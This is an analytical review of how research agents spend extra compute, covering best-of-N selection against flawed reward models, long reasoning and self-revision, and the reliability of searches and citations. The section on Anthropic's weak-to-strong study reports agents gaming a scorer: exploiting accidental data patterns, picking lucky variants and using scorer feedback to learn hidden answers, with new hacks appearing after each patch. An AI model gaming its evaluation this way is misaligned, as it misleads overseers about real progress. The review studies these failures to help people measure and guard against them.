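HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 every candidate has an equal chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy they made misleading only at its highest scores. With roughly 50 or more samples, the tuned rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N, even when the proxy and the true reward disagreed on only the top 5% of responses.

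In a second experiment, they trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one. Some of these proxies produced the same rise and fall, and tuning found the peak. Where a proxy was consistently misleading, the best setting ignored it. The larger reward model served as the "truth", so the experiment didn't measure how well either model matched human judgement.

### Limiting the effect of rare errors

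Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general account of why the decline occurs. They measure the judge's accuracy by ε², its mean squared error on the model's ordinary outputs, and compare best-of-N with a better way of answering the same question. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short of that comparison by at most

RC/N + √(Nε²).

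R is the maximum possible reward, and C measures how rare the better answers are in the model's own output. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises with N because best-of-N can select a particular answer up to N times as often as the model writes it, which can magnify a rare error by the same factor.

Suppose a judge is exactly right except on one output in 10,000, where it gives a worthless answer a perfect score of 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, which would look excellent on any ordinary test, but a pool of 10,000 outputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer.

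The value of N that balances the two terms is proportional to ε^(−2/3), so a judge with an eighth of the error supports a pool four times as large. Beyond this critical N, the guarantee gets worse. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where actual performance gets worse, so the second term isn't just the result of a loose bound. These are worst cases, and performance may hold up better on a real task, but an agent rarely knows the critical N for the question it is working on.

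Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, is based on the reinforcement learning principle of assuming an option is worse than it looks when the evidence about it is poor. The algorithm draws N candidates and computes a cut-off λ such that the average of max(s − λ, 0)/β over the pool equals 1, where s is a candidate's score. It then accepts candidates at random, with probability proportional to how far their scores exceed the cut-off, and returns the first one it accepts. A larger β lowers the cut-off, so more candidates can be accepted.

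No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of about R/β, however many candidates (N) the agent draws. Once N is large enough, the bound on the shortfall becomes √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β, which doesn't depend on N. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which the developer may not know. If performance starts out better than the guarantee, it can fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

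In the experiments, pessimism clearly helped when the reward model was poor and helped much less when it was good. With 8,192 answers per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, by 5.6% relative to the model's unselected answers. Pessimism raised it by 0.9%, with an error margin about as large. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the three tasks weren't statistically significant, and the comparison favoured pessimism, because pessimism used the best β while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 candidates.

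### When best-of-N is optimal

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This is compatible with the apparently opposite conclusion of the paper discussed above, which Block also co-wrote, because the two results concern different questions.

Huang and colleagues study average true quality, while Sriraman and Block study the win rate, which is the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. Sriraman and Block also measure the judge's error by how often it ranks a pair of ordinary answers wrongly. The earlier lower bound relied on rare answers with very high true rewards. Missing these can greatly reduce average quality but hardly affects the win rate, because a breakthrough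 counts as one win, just as a slightly better draft does. If answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and Huang and colleagues also find that a well-tuned best-of-N is near-optimal in that case.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more meaningful target, because developers train most reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers and never observe a numerical "true reward". This argument is good for chat responses but weaker for research, where the size of a success or failure matters. An agent has an excellent win rate if its conclusions are slightly better than the alternative 99 times in 100, but following it may still be a bad idea if the remaining conclusion is disastrous.

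According to both papers, N can be too large. The win-rate bound also has a term that grows with N, and the optimality result assumes that N is tuned. To avoid this problem, Sriraman and Block propose drawing any number of candidates, then choosing at random from the top 1/M of them. In the example with the rare flaw, choosing from the top 1% gives an average quality of about 1.7 however large the pool becomes, while the best of 10,000 is worth nothing. M still needs tuning, because the top 0.1% would consist almost entirely of flawed candidates.

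### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The methods above limit how strongly the agent selects for high scores, but they don't identify suspicious candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead estimates the uncertainty of each candidate's score. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network's predictions are worse for unusual responses, so a large prediction error α suggests that the response is of a kind unfamiliar to the reward model. The agent then selects the candidate with the highest s − λα, where s is the candidate's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

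The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 candidates per question. The figures show accuracy in percent, first at the best pool size and then at 512 candidates.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
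| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. The predictor had trained only on responses to GSM8K questions, yet it also helped on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. On those two sets, the best of the three rules did not use the reward model at all, which is stronger evidence that the reward model failed badly there than that the remedy is strong. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as improving steadily with more candidates, but their summary figures show a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

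A larger predictor network worked less well. It reproduced the reward model's features more accurately, but it did so on unusual responses too, so its errors were less useful for detecting them. Predicting the features of a random network was also much less effective, so the penalty seems to depend on what the reward model has learned.

In one of their case studies, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ranking answers in the expected format higher. Penalising unfamiliar answers could also lead a research agent to reject a real discovery, which may look unlike anything in the training data. Testing an unfamiliar high-scoring answer further would be more sensible than discarding it.

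### The AI co-scientist's tournament

Google's AI co-scientist selects scientific hypotheses by score. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 that generate hypotheses, review them and compare them in simulated debates. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a measure from chess that rises with each win, and by more when the opponent is strong. The system summarises the features of hypotheses that tend to win and passes the summary to the agents that write and revise hypotheses.

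Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypothesis and of the top ten rose from the first tenth of the running time to the last. On a subset of 15 difficult goals, the system's hypotheses eventually rated higher than the "best guesses" of the experts who had set the goals. Gottweis and colleagues found no sign of a plateau, but they warn that the ratings, which the system produces itself, may favour attributes that don't match scientists' preferences or accuracy. Because later hypotheses draw on feedback about which hypotheses win, rising ratings could reflect better science, better debating or both.

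The ratings were checked independently on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions. The ratings therefore help predict correctness on multiple-choice questions. The test doesn't show that they do so for open hypotheses, or that accuracy keeps rising with running time.

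Experts also compared the outputs of four systems on 11 of the goals. The co-scientist received the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst. If the experts had no preference, each system would average 2.5, so the advantage is small for such a small sample. (The experts gave the co-scientist's outputs 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.)

Laboratory experiments provide stronger evidence for particular hypotheses. Some of the drugs the system proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited tumour cells in vitro, and some of its proposed treatment targets for liver fibrosis showed effects in miniature lab-grown liver tissue. The system also proposed an explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria, and this explanation matched a result that a research group had confirmed but not yet published.

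Human experts guided all three projects and chose which experiments to run. In the leukaemia work, oncologists chose which candidates to test from those that had passed a review-score cutoff and a genetic filter. The system and the experts therefore produced the successes together. To find out whether more compute makes a hypothesis more likely to survive an experiment, researchers would have to test hypotheses from both short and long runs, or with both low and high ratings, without letting experts pick the promising ones.

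### Unlimited submissions to a scorer

In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The agents could submit as many results as they liked. The objective score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

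Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The correct labels were outside the agents' working environment, and a remote service scored the agents' predictions. But an agent that can check its score on a test set as often as it likes is in effect training on that set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

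Across the tasks, some agents exploited accidental patterns in the data, tried many random variations and built on the luckiest, or used the scorer's feedback to learn answers it was supposed to hide. On the coding task, they also found ways to get the answers without addressing the research question. The researchers had not predicted these hacks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

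Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. A limit gives the agents fewer draws from which to pick a lucky winner, but at any practical limit they used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. Ten well-chosen submissions can reveal more about a scorer than a hundred random ones, so a count of submissions understates how much selection has occurred.

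The better check was to try the methods on different kinds of problems. The researchers ran the main search on a dataset of chat preferences because it was the hardest of their three to exploit. They then applied two of the methods it produced to mathematics and coding, allowing only the settings to change. The top-scoring method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Harder questions of the same kind weren't an adequate test because, on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder questions.

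Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's production training system. It improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one way of asking the larger model which response was better and suspect that this gave too weak a signal, so a more careful attempt might still succeed.

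## Reasoning for longer and revising one's own work

An agent can put its whole budget into one attempt instead of choosing among many candidates. It can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or revise a finished answer. Some problems require this because their later steps depend on earlier ones, as in a long calculation.

### How errors accumulate

As in the earlier example of Elicit's knowledge state, a chain of n steps with reliability r per step and no repairs is free of errors with probability rⁿ, or about 37% for 1,000 steps at 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this for the length of task that a model completes with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(r). For a 50% chance of success, a reliability of 99% per step gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would barely show on a benchmark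 of short questions, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

This leaves out repair. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, describe an answer as being either correct or wrong at each step. A step turns a correct answer into a wrong one with probability a, and a wrong one into a correct one with probability b. If the answer is correct with probability p₀ at the start, its probability of being correct after i steps is

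L + (1 − a − b)ⁱ(p₀ − L), where L = b/(a + b).

Without repair (b = 0), the probability decays steadily toward zero as before, but with any repair it settles at L instead. In the table, the work starts out correct and each step has a 0.1% chance of making it incorrect.

| Chance of repair per step | Correct after 100 steps | Correct after 1,000 steps | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0% |
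| 0.1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 1% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

Repair hardly matters over 100 steps but becomes the most important factor over 1,000. The formula overstates the benefit of repair, though, because it treats a repair as undoing all the damage at once. An agent that discovers at step 800 that it misread a table at step 50 also has to find and redo whatever relied on that table.

### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

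Both formulas assume a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

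To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns in the model's input. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a long input alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost unaffected by a long correct record but still did worse after a faulty one.

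Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The test also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may partly explain this. Reasoning also let models do much longer sums in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while large models that answered directly couldn't manage more than six. Majority voting over parallel samples with the same number of tokens helped only slightly. So when each step depends on the previous result, sequential reasoning can complete tasks that parallel sampling can't.

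Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures and judged that something like it explained about 20% of those on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and file handling, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

A single wrong value in a model's past output can persist for a long time. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B number the records in a ledger, with reasoning switched off. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's past output, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong value. When a program supplied the correct count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Other reminders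 meant to help did harm. For example, a list of the codes already seen helped the model recognise duplicates but made the counter go wrong in every run.

Reasoning steps can become less reliable even when all the earlier ones are correct. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models the earlier terms of a hidden logical formula and asked for the next one. The models had to cancel out the effect of the earlier terms to find the new one, so each step required more work than the last. Their success at finding the next term collapsed as the formula grew, sooner in small models than in frontier ones. The collapse didn't occur when the models wrote and ran code. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, found a similar limit when they asked over a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols.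 The variants counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly, often guessing a round number such as 500. Variants that reasoned first often used several times as many tokens but counted only slightly further, or less far.

Current models lose accuracy over long sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests them on writing code for 3D scenes that unfold in stages. On one of its tasks, Claude Fable 5.1, running in the coding tool Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra both scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as with a few. Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, so the software around a model affects how much accuracy it loses.

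### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. They compared reasoning lengths in two set-ups. In the controlled one, they told the model in the prompt how hard to think and often how many tokens to use. In the natural one, they left length out of the prompt and ranked five answers to each question from the shortest reasoning to the longest.

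The simplest task was counting. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and end by asking how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost 100% of the time with little or no reasoning and 85–90% of the time with long reasoning, in both set-ups. In the natural set-up with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. Opus 4's reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the distractors.

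In a second task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor. Without any examples, more reasoning led Opus 4 to put less weight on study and more on sleep and stress, which made its predictions worse. Results across the nine models were mixed. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, every model predicted more accurately, and in the controlled set-up the length of reasoning made almost no difference for eight of the nine models.

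The third task used logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives where or does which job. In the natural set-up, accuracy was again lower when reasoning was longer. In the shortest answers the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they often tried every arrangement and kept rechecking earlier deductions. In the controlled set-up the pattern was much less clear, and Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again.

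Telling a model to think for longer comes closer to testing cause and effect than the natural set-up does. In the natural set-up, each question contributes one answer to every rank, so a mix of easy and hard questions can't explain the decline. But a model may also write more because it is already struggling with a question, in which case the difficulty causes the long reasoning. Opus 4's decline on the counting task appeared when the model was told to think for longer, whereas R1's much larger decline appeared only in the natural set-up.

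Longer reasoning also helped in some cases. OpenAI's o3 improved when the distractors were Python code and on the largest logic puzzles, the only size without distracting clues. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to find failures, so their results show that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to existing benchmarks and found the same decline with length, also in models of that generation. Giving the models tools and a planning loop raised scores on clean inputs, but on inputs with distractors the agents did worse than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to guesses based on a distractor, which enter the context and influence later steps.

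In newer models, more reasoning effort has produced both large gains and some losses. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) concerns expressions such as "this" or "here", whose meaning depends on the situation. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, which gives each class of answer equal weight, rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at the highest effort. But accuracy fell for Claude Opus 4.6 between high and maximum effort, and for Gemini 3 Pro between low and high. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events for agents to forecast, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as effort rose to "high", but did not improve further at the next setting. The model also made many more tool calls at high effort, so part of the gain may come from the information it gathered.

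Difficulty explains some of this variation. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length hardly matters on questions that a model almost always or almost never gets right. On questions in between, accuracy is highest when the reasoning is about as long as the model's average correct answer, or slightly shorter. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that the share of steps spent on abandoned lines of thought predicts errors more consistently than length. That fits with self-conditioning, because the abandoned lines of thought stay in the context.

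### Revising an answer without new information

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews research finding that long chains of reasoning grow mostly through self-revision, and that some models reach the correct answer and then change it to a wrong one. The formula from Wang and colleagues shows when revision is worth this risk. Suppose each round spoils 5% of correct answers and fixes 10% of wrong ones, so that L is 67%. If the model first gets a question right 40% of the time, its accuracy rises to 55% after five rounds and 61% after ten. If it first gets a question right 90% of the time, its accuracy falls to 77% and then 71%. With enough rounds, accuracy approaches L however careful the first draft was.

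The agent should therefore revise only where its first answer is less reliable than L, but it is hard to know where that is. Wang and colleagues train small networks to predict p₀, a and b from the question, and keep the first answer if the predicted p₀ is too high. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses a similar pair of probabilities and reports that they stay roughly constant from round to round.

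The evidence that reflection helps agents is thin. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested an agent based on GPT-4.1 on 165 GAIA questions. Another model scored each step, and in some versions the agent reflected on its progress only when the score was low.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No reflection | 92 |
| Reflection at every step | 91 |
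| Reflection when a step scores below 8 | 88 |
| Reflection when a step scores below 5 | 86 |
| Reflection when a step scores below 2 | 93 |
| Best of four attempts, no reflection | 104 |

The team concludes that knowing when to reflect is what matters. But its best rule for when to reflect beat never reflecting by only one question, and the results don't steadily improve or worsen as the agent reflects more often, so chance could explain them. Making four separate attempts helped much more, though four attempts take more compute than one.

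Rewriting a summary carries a similar risk for each statement in it. Suppose an agent condenses its notes 100 times, each time working only from the previous version, and each pass has a 1% chance of dropping a given qualification, such as "in patients under 70". About 37% of the qualifications survive. The agent can recover a lost one only by a lucky guess, because nothing in its context mentions it. If the agent instead checks each version against the original documents and restores half of what is missing, about 98% of the qualifications are present at any time. The rates are illustrative, but the difference between the two procedures doesn't depend on their exact values.

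### Restarts, fresh contexts and outside evidence

An agent can protect its correct answers by revising only when something outside its own reasoning reveals a problem, such as a failed test, a recalculation in code or a source that contradicts a claim. Suppose the rates of spoiling and fixing are the same as before, but the agent revises only answers that fail a check, which passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Each round then spoils 0.5% of correct answers instead of 5%, and fixes 9% of wrong ones instead of 10%. The long-run limit rises from 67% to 95%. This assumes that the check errs independently in each round. A fixed test suite gives the same result for the same answer every time, so a wrong answer that passes is never revised.

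Checking during the work also limits how far an error can spread. A run of 1,000 steps, each 99.9% reliable, succeeds 37% of the time. If the agent uses a perfect check at the end and starts over after each failure, it needs about 2,700 steps on average. If it checks every 100 steps and redoes only the blocks that fail, it needs about 1,100. If the check misses one faulty result in ten, the finished work is correct about 90% of the time with a check after each block, compared with 85% with a single check at the end. This approach requires work that divides into parts the agent can check separately, which is easier for a data analysis than for a judgement about a whole literature.

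When a block fails, the agent should redo it without the failed attempt in its context. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept a running total correct for longer when they could see only the most recent turns. Telling them to recheck their earlier work was less effective. Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic errors during the recheck. A short window suits this task because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. A research agent has to keep a fuller record of its earlier work and check that record against its sources, since a wrong entry could persist, as Serval's altered counter did.

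How long an agent should continue before starting afresh depends on how it organises the work. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs with formal proofs of correctness, compared using a whole budget on one attempt by GPT-5 with splitting it between two. For an agent that worked straight through the task, two attempts became better at 22 model calls. When the system divided the task into subgoals, one attempt remained better up to 1,200 calls. The comparison counts two attempts as a success if either one works, so an agent without a formal check to choose between them would gain less from the second.

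## Reading more sources: completeness, citations and when to stop

Searching can give an agent new information to correct its draft, which rereading the draft cannot. A research agent sends a query, chooses which results to open, extracts the relevant passages, combines them into a conclusion and attaches citations. It also uses what it reads to write the next query. For example, an agent asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure might read a review, notice that the review leaves out a trial, and search for that trial by name.

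Errors can enter at each step. A query can miss a paper that uses different terms, and a summary can drop a qualification or a citation. Many systems divide the loop among several agents, which makes these errors harder to find. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each citation fault in a final report to the agent that introduced it. An agent may invent a claim, omit a citation or cite too few of the sources it used. An agent may also rely on notes that have already lost their citations, and a more careful final writer couldn't fix that.

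The benefit of reading more sources depends on the question. If someone asks which company built a certain bridge, the agent can check a candidate answer against a page or two. If someone asks whether any paper refutes a claim, one such paper is enough for a "yes", but the reliability of a "no" depends on how thoroughly the agent searched.

### Answers that are easy to check

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find. One question asks for a video game released in 1992 and gives clues, such as that the fifth game in its series was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game may mean going through a great many titles, but checking a suggested title takes only a few searches.

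Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured this difference in tool calls. On BrowseComp, the open model GLM-4.5 used 75.3 calls on average to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. The difference was smaller on easier questions. On GAIA, the model K2 needed 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it.

Left alone, the agents often stopped before they had used their allowance. When the researchers told GLM-4.5 to keep looking after its first answer, its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%, but forcing ever longer searches eventually lowered accuracy. Independent attempts raised coverage much further, from 16% with one attempt to 67% with 32. The agent still had to pick the right answer, and here checking was the better use of compute:

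| Method (GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp) | Extra tool calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 attempts | – | 35.7% |
| Majority vote over 32 attempts | about 560 | 40.8% |
| 8 attempts, with votes weighted by a checking agent | about 100 | 45% |

With 32 attempts and repeated checks, accuracy reached 54%. All these figures come from 100 sampled questions, so each has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

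Newer models do far better. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, measured 89.0% for Opus 5 in August 2026 with a budget of 25 search turns.

### Complete lists

Collecting every item that fits a description is a different problem. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table from the web. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025 with its date, city and venue, which takes 533 rows. Each fact is easy to find, but there are many. On average, human annotators took 2.3 hours and consulted 44 pages per task.

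A table counts as a success only if every cell is right and there are no missing or extra rows. The best system succeeded 5.1% of the time. People working alone succeeded 20% of the time, but only ten people were tested, on two tasks each. The agents were better at getting entries right than at finding all of them. Some divided the question into too few searches, gave up after one search failed, or filled gaps from memory. OpenAI's o3, working as a single agent, opened fewer than six pages per task.

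Wong and colleagues then gave the model Kimi K2 up to 128 attempts at each task. They scored individual cells by F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's entries that are right) with recall (the share of the correct entries that the agent found). The best attempt at each task averaged close to 80 out of 100, but fewer than 20% of the tasks had a perfect table among the 128 attempts. Both figures depend on picking the best attempt with the answer key, so a user without the key would do worse.

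The two scores differ so much because small error rates compound over the cells of a table, as they do over the steps of a long task. If errors in a table's 1,000 cells are independent, a system needs 99.84% accuracy per cell to have a 20% chance of getting the whole table right. Real errors cluster, since missing one page can leave out fifty rows, so a system can reach 20% with somewhat lower accuracy per cell.

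Choosing the best whole table also discards correct rows that only the other attempts found. One attempt may miss the concerts in Asia and another those of 2011. If five attempts each find 70% of the rows independently, together they find about 99.8%. The combined table also includes the wrong rows from all five attempts, but the agent can check each row separately, which takes less work than finding it. Combining doesn't recover rows from a page that all five attempts overlook.

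Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report progress in *Web2BigTable*. Their system uses one model to divide each task among up to ten others, which can read one another's findings. They report that it produced perfect tables on 38.5% of WideSearch tasks, averaged over four runs, and on 7.0% without its learned strategies for dividing tasks. It learned these strategies from 20 altered versions of the benchmark's questions, with the correct tables supplied, so they may work less well on other kinds of question.

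A second team ran this system with another model, GLM-5, and got lower scores (*SearchOS-V1*, 2026). Its best F1 scores over three runs were 73.8 for cells and 54.5 for rows, compared with the averages of 80.1 and 63.5 that Huang, Chen and colleagues had reported. The change of model may explain the difference, but the 38.5% needs an independent replication. SearchOS itself scored 80.3 for cells and 56.5 for rows, with recall still below precision.

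Guidance on where to look can improve results more than extra browsing. When SearchOS gave its agents a library of search strategies and instructions for particular websites, they made 39% fewer searches and opened 43% fewer pages, and their score for rows rose by 3.4 points.

### Estimating what is missing

In real research there is no answer key, but the overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how much is missing. Suppose one search finds 60 relevant papers, a second finds 50, and 40 papers appear in both. The second search found 40 of the first search's 60, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the relevant papers, its 50 papers imply a total of 75. The general formula is

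N ≈ n₁n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the overlap. Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different papers, so about 5 remain unseen. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from the 70 already found to about 81.

A larger problem is that the formula assumes the searches are independent. Suppose there are really 100 relevant papers, and one search finds 60 of them and the other finds 50. Independent searches would share about 30 papers. But if both use the same search engine and similar keywords, both will tend to find the prominent papers and miss the obscure ones, so they might share 40, as in the example. Together they would have found 70 papers. The formula would still estimate a total of 75, which implies that 5 papers are missing when 30 are.

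Two runs of the same agent are therefore a poor pair for this estimate. A better pair is a keyword search and one that follows citations from known papers, or searches in two languages. Even these can miss the same studies, such as unpublished ones. The agent should present the estimate as a probable minimum, unless it designed the searches to look in different places. Such searches overlap less than independent ones would, so the formula overstates the total.

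A similar calculation applies to claims of absence. Let π be the probability, before the search, that a refutation exists, and let d be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a refutation exists is

π(1 − d)/(1 − πd).

If π is 30%, this gives about 8% when d is 80% and about 18% when d is 50%. The agent can estimate d by running the same procedure on similar claims with known refutations and measuring the fraction it finds.

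"I found no refutation" is therefore informative only if the reader knows how the agent searched. The agent should list its databases, queries and dates, and say how many results it opened. (A reader also needs some assurance that the agent really carried out the searches it lists.)

### Do the citations hold up?

A larger reading budget usually produces more citations, but the cited page may not exist or may not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten previous-generation systems. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were invented, depending on the system, though some may have pointed to real pages that the archive never saved.

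Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode gave the most links, 113 per question, and had the highest share of invented ones, 13.3%. The same model with ordinary web search invented 4.8% of its links. OpenAI's Deep Research gave 41 links per question and invented 3.5% of them, so a long list isn't necessarily unreliable. But the data contain no evidence that producing more links makes each one more reliable.

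Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because websites block automated visitors.

A citation can link to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and this is harder for readers to notice than a dead link. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Almost every citation pointed to a real record, but a model acting as judge found that 15.9% of 4,649 real citations did not support their claims. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text.

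More searching can make this problem worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) raised the number of tool calls from 2 to 150 for two models. The accuracy of cited claims, when checked against their sources, fell by about 42% on average. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic, so checking only links and topics would have missed the decline. The paper suggests that the models had too much information to combine accurately. Longer searches may also have led them to make more specific claims, which need more exact support.

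*DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two measures of citation quality. Citation accuracy is the share of a report's citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the number of correct citations divided by the number the report could have made from its listed sources. In the paper's example, 4 of 7 citations are correct, so accuracy is 57%. The report could have made 10 correct citations, so thoroughness is 40%. A fair assessment needs both measures, because an agent could get perfect thoroughness by citing every source after every sentence, which would make its accuracy very low.

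Neither measure detects a one-sided selection of sources. Suppose six trials found that a drug works and four found that it doesn't. A report that lists only the six favourable trials, and cites each correctly wherever it applies, gets a perfect score on both. An auditor has to search for the opposing evidence separately and check whether the report includes it.

Agents can also lose good citations when they revise. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that revised reports from OpenAI's Deep Research had on average 7.0 fewer supported claims and 11.2 fewer citations than the first drafts. After Sonar Deep Research reflected on its own reports, 68% of the new versions had no citations. Storing each claim with its source, separately from the report, makes such losses easy to detect. SearchOS similarly records the source of each table entry when it extracts the information.

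### Ten sources that count as one

Ten accurate citations may contain only one piece of evidence. Suppose a newspaper would report an event with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it didn't. Its report multiplies the odds that the event happened by 4. Three such reports, if independent, multiply them by 64. If nine other websites copy the first newspaper without checking, the ten reports multiply the odds by only 4. An agent that treats them as independent will instead multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

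The agent should therefore trace each source to its origin and count the origins. Shared wording, the same unusual error and a common press release are signs of copying. Two scientific papers can share an origin without copying, for example if they analyse the same patients. A review and the trials it summarises also shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Machine-written pages make it harder to tell whether sources are independent. A language model can paraphrase one article into ten that share no sentences, so comparing the wording won't reveal the common source. Several pages may also repeat a mistake that one model learned in training, even though no page copied another. If the research agent uses a related model, it may have learned the same mistake and take the pages as confirmation. When the agent can't find where a claim originated, it should treat all the pages that repeat it as one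 weak source and give them less weight than a single original measurement.

### When to stop

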